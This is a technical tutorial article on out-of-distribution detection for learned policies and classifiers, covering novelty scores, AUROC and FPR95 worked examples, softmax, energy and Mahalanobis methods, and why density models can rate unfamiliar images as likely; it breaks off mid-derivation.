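# Out-of-distribution detection for recognizing when a learned policy leaves its competence

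## What does it mean for a policy to leave its competence, and how could a novelty score reveal it?

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognizing when an input to a machine-learning system comes from a different source than the data the system learned from. Such a system is dependable, at best, in situations resembling its training data, and it has no built-in way to signal that it has left them. A detector scores how unfamiliar each input is, and when the score gets too high, the system can hand the decision to a human, an expert system or a safe fallback. This is called *deferral*.

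### A policy and its training data

A *policy* is the learned rule that maps what a system observes to what it does. A small standard example is Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft that must land gently on a pad. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) trained a policy for it by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) in *OOD-RL-Bench*, a test suite for detectors. The *state* of the simulation consists of eight numbers: two for position, two for velocity, one each for tilt and rate of rotation, and two flags for whether the legs touch the ground. The *observation* is what the policy receives. It is normally the same eight numbers, but a broken sensor can make it differ from the state. The policy chooses among four *actions*: do nothing, or fire the left, main or right engine. A *rollout* is one run from start to end, here at most 500 steps. After 210,000 steps of training, the policy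 averaged a return of about 230, which counts as solving this game.

Those training steps came from a particular mix of situations, with one set of engine strengths and with working sensors. Statisticians call the source of such a mix a distribution. Data from the same distribution are *in-distribution*, and data from a different one are *out-of-distribution*, or OOD. In a *covariate shift*, the inputs look different but the right answer stays the same, as when a policy trained on daytime camera images has to work at dusk. In a *semantic shift*, the input contains, or the task requires, something new, such as a kind of object that never appeared in training. A shift is *near* if the unfamiliar data closely resemble the training data and *far* if they plainly do not.

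None of this determines where the boundary of the distribution lies. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) brightened a set of test photographs by factors of two, three and four, and an image classifier's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, 55% and 38%, respectively. Deciding at which step the photographs became out-of-distribution involves a choice. Guérin and colleagues note that, strictly, only the training examples are in-distribution beyond dispute.

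### Why a network answers anyway

The lander's policy is a neural network that takes eight numbers as input. It multiplies and adds them using weights fixed in training, and outputs four numbers, each an estimate of the future reward from one action. The policy selects the action with the largest estimate. Because one estimate is always the largest, the policy always selects an action, either firing an engine or doing nothing, even if the input comes from a random number generator instead of an ordinary descent. The calculation never compares the input with the training data.

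Classifiers behave the same way, and their confidence scores are unreliable. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed pure random noise to a network trained on handwritten digits. The network classified the noise as digits with an average predicted probability of 91%.

### Scores, thresholds and how to grade them

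A *novelty score* measures how unfamiliar an input, an action or a whole trajectory is. A crude score for the lander would take each reading's distance from its training average, divide it by that reading's usual spread, and add up the results. Other scores use the *embedding*, the vector of internal features that a network computes from its input. The *threshold* is the score above which an alarm goes off. Engineers usually set it with a *calibration set*, familiar data held back from training.

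Suppose a detector has scored ten moments from lander rollouts, five familiar and five not:

| Moments | Scores |
|---|---|
| Familiar | 1, 2, 3, 5, 7 |
| Unfamiliar | 4, 6, 8, 9, 10 |

The *detection rate* is the share of cases that should raise an alarm and do. The *false alarm rate* is the share of familiar cases that raise one. Both depend on the threshold:

| Threshold | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
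|---|---|---|
| 7.5 | 3 of 5 (60%) | 0 of 5 (0%) |
| 5.5 | 4 of 5 (80%) | 1 of 5 (20%) |
| 3.5 | 5 of 5 (100%) | 2 of 5 (40%) |

To compare detectors without depending on one threshold, researchers usually use the *AUROC*, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". It equals the chance that a random unfamiliar case scores higher than a random familiar one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The toy set has 5 × 5 = 25 such pairs. The unfamiliar moment with a score of 4 scores higher than three familiar ones, the one with a 6 scores higher than four, and the other three score higher than all five. That is 22 of the 25 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.88.

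*FPR95* is the false alarm rate when the threshold is set to catch 95% of unfamiliar cases. With only five such cases, that means catching all five, so the threshold has to be below their lowest score, 4, and FPR95 is 40%. The lowest-scoring case alone determines this figure. If that moment had scored 7.5 instead of 4, FPR95 would halve to 20%, while the AUROC would rise only from 0.88 to 0.96.

Neither figure reflects how rare unfamiliar moments are. If 10 out of 1,000 moments are unfamiliar, the detector at the middle threshold catches 8 of them but also raises 198 false alarms. About 4% of its alarms are then genuine, even with an AUROC of 0.88.

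### Unfamiliar is not the same as wrong

The detector described so far estimates whether an input is unlike the training data, but the person who has to trust the lander wants to know whether the policy will act wrongly on that input. The two are easy to confuse because a policy tends to do well on data like its training data and worse elsewhere. However, it can also fail on familiar inputs and succeed on unfamiliar ones.

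Guérin and colleagues give the second question its own vocabulary. The *model scope* of a network is the set of inputs on which that particular network is correct. For a policy the matching notion is *competence*, the set of situations in which this particular policy acts correctly. Retrain the network, and its scope moves, while the in-distribution set stays put. Crossing the two questions gives four cases, here with invented episodes from the lander's life:

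| | The policy acts rightly | The policy acts wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar** | The lander sinks upright toward the pad, a little fast. The policy fires the main engine. | The lander touches down with one leg low, as it often did in training, but the policy never mastered this. It cuts the engine too soon and tips over. |
| **Unfamiliar** | The lander starts far higher than in any training run. It only needs slowing, and the policy slows it. | The tilt sensor fails and reports zero while the lander rolls over. The policy fires the main engine and drives the craft sideways. |

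A perfect detector of unfamiliarity would still fail in two of these cells. It would miss the botched touchdown, which reduces safety, and interrupt the high descent unnecessarily, which reduces availability. For a classifier facing a wholly new class of object, the lower-left cell is empty, because a network that can only output "cat" or "dog" cannot classify a frog correctly. A policy can still act correctly when it meets something new. Braking is the right response to an animal on the road whether or not training included that animal.

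The ten toy scores show how much the AUROC depends on the question being asked. If the policy acts wrongly at the moments scoring 3, 6, 8 and 10 and rightly at the other six, the wrong moment scores higher in 17 of the 24 pairs of a wrong and a right moment. The AUROC drops from 0.88 to 0.71, although the scores are the same.

Real systems can fare worse. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) tests a deliberately simple novelty monitor on a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The monitor checked brightness, saturation and two other bulk properties of each image. It flagged about 19% of ordinary test images. The network got about 21% of the flagged images wrong and 20% of the rest, so the alarm carried almost no information about error. Under heavy artificial noise, though, the network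 failed on 82% of images and the monitor flagged every one.

Guérin and colleagues conclude that researchers should grade monitors directly on the errors they catch, since anyone with a labeled test set can count those errors. This is hard to dispute for classifiers, at least when the test set resembles what the system will meet. Errors are harder to count for a policy. A lander's engine burn, for example, is seldom right or wrong by itself, because that depends on what the policy does next, and the outcome may not be known until the lander is down. The literature also distinguishes error detection from out-of-distribution detection. In their survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024) reserve the term "misclassification detection" for finding errors on in-distribution data.

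### An agent picks its own next input

Unlike an image classifier, whose output has no effect on the next picture, the lander's policy helps to produce its own future inputs. It can therefore leave its competence even if nothing in the outside world has changed. Each burn changes the velocity and tilt that the policy will face a moment later. A slightly late burn leaves the craft faster and more tilted than it usually was in training. The policy was trained less on such states, so it makes more errors, and these take the craft even further from the states that were common in training.

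Researchers know this best from imitation learning, in which a policy, such as one controlling a robot arm, copies an expert's demonstrations, which contain only the states the expert visited. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) describes the resulting cycle, known as *compounding errors*, and the standard remedy, DAgger, which runs the learned policy, asks the expert for the correct action in the states the policy reached, adds those answers to the training data and retrains the policy. How bad the cycle can get depends on the task. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves, for a worst-case construction, that an early mistake can grow by a factor of 17/16 with every step until it reaches a ceiling. At that rate, a mistake grows more than four hundredfold in a hundred steps. The construction shows that such growth is possible, but doesn't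 establish that it is typical of robot arms.

Because of this feedback, a detector must also raise its alarm early enough, since one that sounds once the lander is upside down is correct but too late to help. The score's inputs matter too. Mittag and colleagues simulate a delayed sensor by replacing each recorded observation with one from up to ten steps earlier. Each reading is still ordinary on its own, so a score computed from one state at a time can't detect the delay. The delay shows only in the mismatch between readings and time, or between readings and actions.

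Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022) conclude more broadly, in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics*, that competence belongs to the whole robot, and that a learned component is competent only relative to how the rest of the system uses its output. Their main example is a delivery drone. Its vision network can probably miss an unfamiliar bird far away without consequence, but the drone crashes if the network misses a nearby tree. A novelty score computed from the network alone could be the same in both cases.

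A robot always has to choose some action, so the drone also needs a fallback for after the alarm. That fallback needs its own safety analysis, because landing immediately can be dangerous above a busy road. Inputs within one trip also resemble one another. A vehicle trained on all kinds of weather will usually meet only one kind on a given drive. If it handles that kind badly, it may miss many obstacles in a row, which is harder to tolerate than an occasional miss.

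On the same view, a robot can act to stay in familiar conditions, which a classifier cannot do. A drone, for instance, can avoid aggressive maneuvers in regions where it has little data. Sinha and colleagues present all this as a research agenda, with no algorithm or experiment, and they concede that certified combinations of monitor and fallback barely exist for complex systems. Their argument does establish that a detector's score alone is not enough to determine whether a robot is safe.

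### Early work

The first novelty scores for learned policies predate the term "out-of-distribution detection". In 1992, Dean Pomerleau was training small networks to steer a van from camera images, using about three minutes of human driving as data. His paper *Input Reconstruction Reliability Estimation* describes training such a network to also reproduce the camera image from its own internal features. On a quarter-mile test road that widened from one lane to two, the error in the reproduced image had a correlation of 0.92 with the error in steering. The van drove more slowly when reproduction got worse, and it could switch between networks trained for different roads. Pomerleau attributed the close match between unfamiliar input and wrong steering to the network's few internal units and the narrow range of its training, and neither condition holds for large modern networks.

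Two years later, Christopher Bishop's *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation* treated novel inputs as a general obstacle to using neural networks in industry. Bishop proposed estimating the density of the training data around a new input and distrusting the network where that density is low. He tried the method on monitoring oil flow in pipelines.

The current wave of research dates from June 2016, when *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al.) listed robustness to changed conditions among the practical problems of AI safety. Its example is a cleaning robot that moves from a factory to an office, uses harsh chemicals that were fine on the factory floor, and tries to wash the office pets with soap. Amodei and colleagues wanted a system in new conditions to perform well often and to recognize when it is performing badly, so that it can act conservatively or ask for human input.

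In October, Hendrycks and Gimpel supplied the baseline for later methods. They asked separately whether a classifier is in error and whether an input comes from another distribution, but tried the same score on both questions. The score is the highest probability the classifier gives to any class, and low values count as suspicious. It can rank inputs usefully even when it is misleading as a probability. The noise images received an average score of 91%, but real digits usually received an even higher one, so the AUROC for telling noise from digits was 0.90.

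Researchers dispute whether a novelty score of this kind ranks inputs by the right property. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that it measures uncertainty about which known label fits. A network trained only to tell cats from dogs may label an airplane without such uncertainty if the airplane happens to share the feature that separates the two animals.

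## How do scores taken from a network's own outputs and features work?

A detector can often score an input using numbers the network has already computed. A classifier turns the input into an embedding, the embedding into one number per class, called a *logit*, and the logits into probabilities. *Post-hoc* scores use these numbers without changing the trained network, so they are easy to add to an existing system.

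### Scores from the outputs

The *softmax* function turns the logits f₁, …, fₙ into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

pⱼ = exp(fⱼ) / (exp(f₁) + … + exp(fₙ))

Hendrycks and Gimpel's baseline uses the largest of these, the *maximum softmax probability*. The score is 1 − max pⱼ, so higher means more unfamiliar. Because exponentials grow so fast, a modest lead in the logits becomes a probability near 1. For example, logits of (10, 2, 1) give the top class a probability of 0.9995.

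Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, made two changes to this baseline and called the result ODIN. The first divides every logit by a *temperature* T before applying the softmax. Suppose a photo of a dog gets logits of 10 for dog, 6 for cat and 0 for both car and truck, while an unfamiliar image gets 10, 5, 5 and 5. The ordinary softmax gives nearly equal top probabilities, 0.982 and 0.980, because logits far below the top one add very little to its denominator. At T = 10, the top probabilities are 0.416 and 0.355. A high temperature makes the score depend on the top class's average lead over all the others. Liang and colleagues found that this lead tends to be larger for familiar images.

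The other change shifts every pixel by a tiny amount ε, in whichever direction raises the top probability S:

x̃ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ log S(x; T))

To a first approximation, the shift raises log S by ε times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's components. Familiar images tend to have larger gradients, so the same shift raises their top probability more. ODIN's novelty score is 1 − S(x̃; T).

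Papers on these methods usually set the threshold so that 95% of familiar inputs pass, and report the share of unfamiliar inputs that also pass. They call this figure FPR95 too, because they count familiar inputs as the positive cases. Subtracting it from 100% gives the detection rate at a 5% false alarm rate. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, ODIN raised that rate from 65.3% to 95.7% on cropped images from another collection, TinyImageNet. However, Liang and colleagues chose T and ε separately for each unfamiliar dataset, using 1,000 of its images, and a deployed system seldom has such a sample. *Generalized ODIN* (2020) needs only familiar data to choose ε.

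The softmax discards the overall level of the logits, and no temperature can recover it. Subtracting 5 from each of the logits (10, 2, 1) gives (5, −3, −4). The softmax depends only on differences between logits, so both sets produce the same probabilities, although the network responded much more strongly in the first case. The simplest remedy is to skip the softmax and use the negative of the largest logit, which is −10 for the first set and −5 for the second. *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (2019) proposed this score, *MaxLogit*, as a baseline for classifiers with many classes. MaxLogit also works better when some classes are nearly identical. If two similar dog breeds both get a logit of 10, the softmax splits the probability between them and the image looks suspicious, while the largest logit is still 10. The other logits also carry some information. *Out-of-Distribution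 Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration* (Shijo, Yoshihama and colleagues, 2025) combined the largest logit with several of the next largest and lowered the share of missed images by 6.73% compared with MaxLogit.

The *energy* score uses all the logits. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, define it as

E(x) = −T · log(exp(f₁/T) + … + exp(fₙ/T))

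The name comes from physics, where low-energy states are more probable. With T = 1, the energies of the two toy sets are about −10 and −5, so the second looks more unfamiliar. The formula also explains a weakness of the softmax score. The logarithm of the top probability equals E(x) + max fⱼ, and familiar inputs tend to have lower energy and a higher largest logit, so the two terms partly cancel. In a real example from Liu and colleagues, a CIFAR-10 photo and a photo of a house number received top probabilities of 1.0 and 0.99, but energies of −11.19 and −7.11.

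Across six unfamiliar datasets, the energy score raised the average detection rate of a CIFAR-10 network from 49% to 67%. The average AUROC rose only from 0.909 to 0.919, and it fell on two of the six datasets. Liu and colleagues argue that energy follows the probability density of the inputs because training lowers it on familiar data. But adding a constant to every logit of an input leaves the training loss unchanged, so the loss doesn't directly set the input's energy. Familiar inputs usually have lower energy, but this is better read as an observed regularity than as a guarantee. Liu and colleagues widened the gap by retraining the network to give familiar images low energy and a large collection of unrelated images high energy, which requires unfamiliar examples.

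### Distances between embeddings

The embedding typically has hundreds of numbers, many more than a ten-class network has logits. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, measure how far a new embedding z lies from those of the training data. They assume that the embeddings of each class j form a Gaussian cloud with its own mean μⱼ, and that all the clouds share one shape, described by a covariance matrix Σ. Apart from a constant, the log density of class j at z is then

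−½ zᵀΣ⁻¹z + μⱼᵀΣ⁻¹z − ½ μⱼᵀΣ⁻¹μⱼ

The first term is the same for every class, so it cancels from the class probabilities. The rest is linear in z, like the logits of a network's last layer. Gaussian clouds would therefore produce a softmax classifier, and Lee and colleagues take this as a reason to expect such clouds. The inference is loose, because other distributions also lead to linear logits. Still, the derivation shows that the class probabilities leave out the canceled term, which grows as z moves away from most of the data.

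The *Mahalanobis distance* keeps that term. The novelty score is the squared distance to the nearest class:

M(z) = minⱼ (z − μⱼ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μⱼ)

Suppose the embedding has two independent features, with variances of 1 and 0.01. An offset of 2 from the mean on the first feature gives a squared Mahalanobis distance of 2²/1 = 4. An offset of 0.5 on the second gives 0.5²/0.01 = 25. The second offset is shorter but much more unusual, because it is five standard deviations from the mean instead of two.

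With a CIFAR-10 network, this distance score detected 54.5% of house-number photos at a 5% false alarm rate, compared with 32.5% for the softmax baseline and 86.6% for ODIN. Lee and colleagues raised detection to 96.4% by adding an ODIN-like shift to the image and combining distances from several layers of the network. These additions accounted for most of the improvement over the softmax baseline.

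The division by variance can also hurt. Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, split the distance into its separate directions for a network trained on CIFAR-100, a set with 100 classes, and tested on CIFAR-10. The 120 directions with the largest variance distinguished the two datasets. In the remaining directions, familiar and unfamiliar images lay about equally far from the mean, yet these directions made up much of the total and obscured the difference. The fix is to fit one more Gaussian to all the training data without regard to class, and to subtract the distance to it, M₀:

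relative score = M(z) − M₀(z)

In the two-feature example, suppose the classes are spread out along the first axis, so that the overall variance is 4 there and still 0.01 on the second axis, and suppose the nearest class has the same mean as the whole dataset. The offset on the first axis now scores 4 − 1 = 3, and the offset on the second scores 25 − 25 = 0. The relative score ignores directions that don't distinguish the classes. This raised the AUROC from 0.75 to 0.81 in Ren and colleagues' experiment, but it also means the score misses novelty that lies in those directions.

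Both scores depend on the Gaussian assumption. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) avoids it by storing the training embeddings and measuring the distance from a new embedding to its k-th nearest stored neighbor. It first scales every embedding to length 1, so a new embedding (6, 8) becomes (0.6, 0.8). If the stored embeddings are (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6) and (0, 1), its distances to them are 0.89, 0.28 and 0.63, and the score for k = 2 is 0.63. A k above 1 prevents a single stray training example from making nearby inputs look familiar. The method works for embeddings distributed in any shape, but it has to store the training embeddings and search them for every new input.

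### Detectors that need their own training

*Deep SVDD* (deep support vector data description) trains a network φ to map familiar inputs close to a fixed point c. Training minimizes the average of ‖φ(x) − c‖² over familiar data, and the same squared distance is the novelty score. Unfamiliar inputs should land farther from c and so score higher. However, the network could reach zero training loss by mapping every input to c, which would make the score useless. The original method makes this harder by fixing c in advance and removing the constant terms from the network's layers, which could otherwise let it output c regardless of the input.

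*Random network distillation* uses two networks. One has fixed random weights, and the other learns to predict the first one's output on familiar data. The squared prediction error is the novelty score. The method comes from reinforcement learning, where it is used to reward agents for reaching new states. A one-dimensional example shows why it can work. Suppose the fixed function is x² and the learner is a straight line fitted at x = 0 and x = 1, which gives the line y = x. Halfway between these points, the squared error is 0.06. At x = 3, the line predicts 3 while the fixed function gives 9, so the squared error is 36. But if the fixed function were also a straight line, the learner would match it everywhere and the score would always be zero. The method needs a learner that predicts well on familiar data and poorly elsewhere, but the training objective only enforces good predictions on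 familiar data.

### What carries over to a policy

Most of these scores were designed for classifiers. A policy has actions instead of classes, and its actions may be continuous, such as a steering angle.

| Score | Policy with a few discrete actions | Policy with continuous actions |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability, ODIN | Probability of the likeliest action | At most the spread of the action distribution |
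| MaxLogit, energy | Logits of the actions, if the policy has them | No direct counterpart |
| Mahalanobis | Embedding, with one Gaussian overall or one per action or task | Embedding, with one Gaussian overall or one per task |
| Relative Mahalanobis | Needs some grouping in place of classes | Needs some grouping in place of classes |
| Nearest neighbor, Deep SVDD, random network distillation | Unchanged | Unchanged |

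Even when a policy has an output comparable to a classifier's confidence, that output may not show whether the input is familiar. A robot facing a pillar may give "left" and "right" a probability of one half each because both are fine, so a low top probability does not imply an unfamiliar scene. A common design for continuous actions learns one spread for the action distribution and uses it for every input, so a score based on that spread never changes.

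The Lunar Lander policy's four outputs estimate future reward, so treating them as logits would make states with poor prospects look unfamiliar. When the lander is about to tip over, the estimates for every action are low, so the energy computed from them is high, even if training included thousands of such moments.

Scores based on embeddings avoid these difficulties, but the class labels are still missing. This affects the relative Mahalanobis distance most, because with only one group the two Gaussians it compares are identical and the score is always zero. An engineer could group the training data by action, task or phase of flight, but has to decide which grouping matters. In reinforcement learning, the engineer also has to decide whether the detector should count the early, unskilled attempts in the training data as familiar. If it does, it will also treat a tumbling lander as familiar.

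Language models that write summaries can be used to test these scores without class labels. In *AP-OOD*, Hofmann, Huber and colleagues (2026) used a summarization model trained on one collection of news articles and tried to detect articles from other publishers, Reddit posts and chat dialogues. They averaged the embeddings of all the words in an input and fitted a single Gaussian. The Mahalanobis distance reached an average AUROC of 0.88, compared with 0.80 for nearest neighbors and 0.92 for Deep SVDD. With embeddings from the model's output side, nearest neighbors and Deep SVDD both reached 0.88, and Mahalanobis distance reached 0.86.

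Averaging embeddings can hide novelty. In a toy example by Hofmann and colleagues, each familiar sequence has one embedding near (1, 1) and another near (−1, −1), while each unfamiliar one has embeddings near (−1, 1) and (1, −1). Both averages lie near (0, 0), so no distance between averages can tell the sequences apart. Their method learns which parts of a sequence to weight, and raised the average AUROC on inputs to 0.99. A detector that averages embeddings over a whole rollout would have the same problem.

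### Do these scores answer the right question?

Li and colleagues object that softmax scores measure uncertainty about which known label applies, and the same objection applies to other scores based on logits. They also object that scores based on embeddings measure only whether the features are unusual. A classifier is trained only to separate the known classes, so its features may lack the information that would reveal a new one.

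Their simplest demonstration used a network trained to distinguish airplanes, cats and trucks, which it did with 95% accuracy. The network had not been trained to tell dogs from cats, and when shown dogs, it gave them almost the same embeddings as cats. The Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the familiar images with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing.

To see how far the problem extends to larger networks, Li and colleagues tested four networks trained on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. They gave the detector an unrealistic advantage by training a linear classifier, which they call an Oracle, on embeddings labeled as familiar or unfamiliar. On held-out images from the same sources, the Oracle still couldn't cleanly separate the harder datasets. On a set of new object classes, its error was more than 5% even with a very large network pretrained on internet-scale data.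 Li and colleagues call the Oracle's remaining error irreducible for any score based on these features. That is slightly too strong, because the Oracle can draw only a flat boundary, while Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbor scores can draw curved ones. But those scores are computed without labeled unfamiliar examples, and even the best of the standard scores did worse than the Oracle.

A second experiment concerns features that separate familiar from unfamiliar images but are obscured by irrelevant ones. Li and colleagues used both kinds of images to find the main directions of variation, then kept 32, 64, 128 or 256 of them, whichever number gave the best result. This raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points on average. For one network, however, the directions that helped most with new object classes worsened detection of textures and of plant and animal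 photos. Relative Mahalanobis distance addresses the same problem using only familiar data, but it brought little or no gain on the two transformer networks.

Logit-based scores both flag familiar images and miss unfamiliar ones. Many ImageNet photos show several objects, so the network is rightly unsure about the label even though the photo is familiar. When Li and colleagues compared only such photos with new object classes, the AUROC was around 0.6. The network also labeled images of striped textures so confidently that the scores did about as well as chance. Across 14 networks and three unfamiliar datasets, logit-based scores missed more than 60% of unfamiliar images on average at a 5% false alarm rate.

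Li and colleagues also tested several proposed remedies:

- **Combining embeddings and logits.** Adding the two kinds of score helped on textures but not consistently elsewhere, and it can't help when the embeddings themselves overlap.
- **Measuring disagreement among several plausible networks.** More familiar data makes the networks agree more, so this signal weakens as training data grow, although unfamiliar inputs are as possible as before.
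- **Adding an "anything else" class.** A network that learned keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as "anything else", recognized bottles and cans as unfamiliar but did poorly on hamsters and mice.
- **Training the network to be unsure about a set of outliers.** This improved detection of most new classes, but cost more than 10% in accuracy on familiar classes whose appearance had changed.

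The best defense of post-hoc scores is that a detector can be useful without answering the question exactly, as long as it ranks the inputs a system actually meets well enough. Some of the failures can also be fixed without unfamiliar data. *Mahalanobis++* (2025) attributes part of the problem to embedding lengths, which vary too much for the Gaussian assumption to hold. Scaling every embedding to length 1 before fitting the Gaussians consistently improved detection across 44 networks.

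Pasarkar and Dieng (2026), in *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, measure how much a new input would add to the diversity of the training data instead of fitting Gaussians. Their diversity measure behaves like a count of distinct items. Two identical embeddings count as 1, and two at right angles count as 2. Adding a third embedding to an identical pair leaves the count at 1 if it matches them and raises it to 1.8 if it is at right angles to them. The novelty score is the increase in the logarithm of this count, computed for each of the most likely classes and weighted by the classifier's probabilities. An optional term subtracts the effect on the whole dataset, much as the relative Mahalanobis distance does. Keeping only the main direction of each class makes the calculation fast.

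Pasarkar and Dieng compared the scores on ImageNet, averaging over three networks and five unfamiliar datasets:

| Score | Average AUROC | Detection rate at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Vendi Novelty Score | 0.885 | 61% |
| Relative Mahalanobis with scaled embeddings | 0.868 | 55% |
| Nearest neighbor | 0.791 | 47% |
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.817 | 40% |

These are real gains over the 2016 baseline, and the new score kept its accuracy when it used only 1% of the training data. But on the hardest of the five datasets, its AUROC was 0.752 and it detected only 24% of the unfamiliar images. Pasarkar and Dieng also tuned its settings on images of random noise, which they acknowledge may not resemble the inputs a deployed system receives.

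Scores computed from the final embedding or logits can't help the network that confused dogs with cats, because inputs with the same final embedding also have the same logits and therefore the same scores. Earlier layers may still hold the missing information, which could be why combining layers helped Lee and colleagues so much. Training on more classes also forces a network to keep more distinctions, and Li and colleagues agree that this generally improves detection. A policy may keep fewer distinctions than a broad classifier, because it needs only those that affect its actions. For example, training a driving policy to brake for every animal does little to make it represent a deer differently from a dog.

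## Why can a density model rate unfamiliar data as more likely than its own training data?

Most of the scores described so far come from networks trained for another task, whereas a *density model* learns the distribution of the training data. It gives every input x a probability density p(x), and training raises the density at the training examples. The total probability must stay at 1, so raising the density in one place lowers it somewhere else. The natural novelty score is −log p(x), which Bishop proposed in 1994, now with a deep network estimating the density. On images, this score can rank unfamiliar pictures as more familiar than the training data.

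### Three kinds of density model

*Autoregressive models*, such as PixelCNN, go through the pixels in order and predict each one from those before it. Adding up the logs of these predicted probabilities gives the log probability of the image:

log p(x) = log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + log p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) + …

A *normalizing flow*, such as Glow, is an invertible function f that turns an image x into a vector z of the same length. Training shapes f so that the vectors of training images look like samples from a standard Gaussian, in which every coordinate is independent with mean 0 and variance 1. The density of an image is then

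log p(x) = log p_Z(f(x)) + log |det ∂f/∂x|

The last part, the *volume term*, measures how much f stretches the space around x. If f doubles all lengths along a line, it spreads the same probability over twice the length, so the density before stretching is twice the density after.

A *variational autoencoder*, or VAE, compresses an image into a short code and learns to rebuild images from codes. The density it assigns to an image x is an average over all the codes that could have produced x, and researchers can only approximate this average.

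Researchers compare these models using *bits per dimension*, which is −log₂ p(x) divided by the number of pixel values. A lower value means the input is more likely under the model, so this figure can serve directly as a novelty score.

### The failure on house numbers

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained Glow on CIFAR-10's photos of animals and vehicles. They then tested it on SVHN, a collection of house-number photos, and on artificial images:

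| Images given to the CIFAR-10 model | Average bits per dimension |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, training photos | 3.386 |
| CIFAR-10, test photos | 3.464 |
| SVHN, house numbers | 2.389 |
| A uniform gray image | 0.589 |
| Random pixels | 15.773 |

Each image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 pixel values, so the gap of 1.075 bits per value between the test photos and the house numbers adds up to about 3,300 bits per image. The model therefore assigns a typical house number about 2³³⁰⁰ times the density of a typical test photo.

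Glow also gave a higher density to handwritten digits (MNIST) after training on pictures of clothing (FashionMNIST), and to house numbers after training on celebrity faces or on ImageNet. PixelCNN and a VAE failed on the two pairs that Nalisnick and colleagues tried, CIFAR-10 with SVHN and FashionMNIST with MNIST. But a Glow trained on house numbers correctly gave CIFAR-10 photos a lower density, so the failure depends on which dataset is used for training. Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, measured an AUROC of 0.063 for a flow trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on SVHN, and 0.987 with the datasets swapped. For diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, the figures were 0.064 and 0.996.

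The volume term produced the high density that Glow gave the house-number images, but it can't fully explain the failure. A version of Glow with the same volume term for every input also rated those images as more likely than its training data. Averaging five separately trained models made almost no difference, and the gap was present throughout training.

What makes this a puzzle is that the same models never generate house numbers. Samples from a CIFAR-10 model look like CIFAR-10 photos.

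### High density, almost no samples

A distribution can be densest at a point far from nearly all of its samples, as a standard Gaussian in 1,000 dimensions shows. Its log density is −‖x‖²/2 plus a constant, which is highest at the origin. But the squares of a sample's 1,000 coordinates average about 1, so the sample lies about √1000 ≈ 31.6 from the origin. The log density there is about 1000/2 = 500 nats below the peak (a nat is the unit of a natural logarithm, about 1.44 bits).

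Suppose the unfamiliar data come from a Gaussian with the same center but a variance of 0.25. Their squared distance from the origin averages 250, so their log density under the original Gaussian averages only 125 nats below the peak. On average, they score 375 nats above the model's own samples. The standard deviation of the log density of the model's own samples is only about 22 nats, so the AUROC is practically 0. Bad training can't be the cause, because the Gaussian is a perfect model of its own samples.

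The unfamiliar points lie at a radius of about 15.8, where the density is about 10¹⁶³ times higher than at a radius of 31.6. But a thin shell at half the radius has about 10³⁰¹ times less volume. Probability is density times volume, so the model almost never produces a sample there.

The *typical set* is the set of points whose log density is close to the average for samples. Here that is the shell around radius 31.6. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) proposed that images of house numbers are like the points nearer the center, and that a detector should check whether an input is in the typical set instead of whether its density is high. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2020) starts from the same mismatch between typical and dense regions.

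A point in the typical set can still be unusual, though. In a 1,000-dimensional standard Gaussian, the point (31.6, 0, 0, …, 0) has a typical log density, yet no realistic number of samples would include anything like it. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, also object that the typical set's boundary is arbitrary. If a coin that lands heads 75% of the time is tossed 100 times, the most likely sequence is all heads. It is about 850 billion times as likely as any particular sequence with 75 heads, but it lies outside the typical set. Replacing one of the typical sequences with all heads would give a set of the same size with slightly more probability, and the goal of detecting novelty gives no reason to prefer the original set.

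Nalisnick and colleagues' analysis of Glow extends the Gaussian calculation. They approximate log p by a quadratic around a point x₀ and assume that both datasets have x₀ as their mean. The difference in average log density between unfamiliar and familiar data is then roughly

½ · Tr[H · (Σ_unfamiliar − Σ_familiar)]

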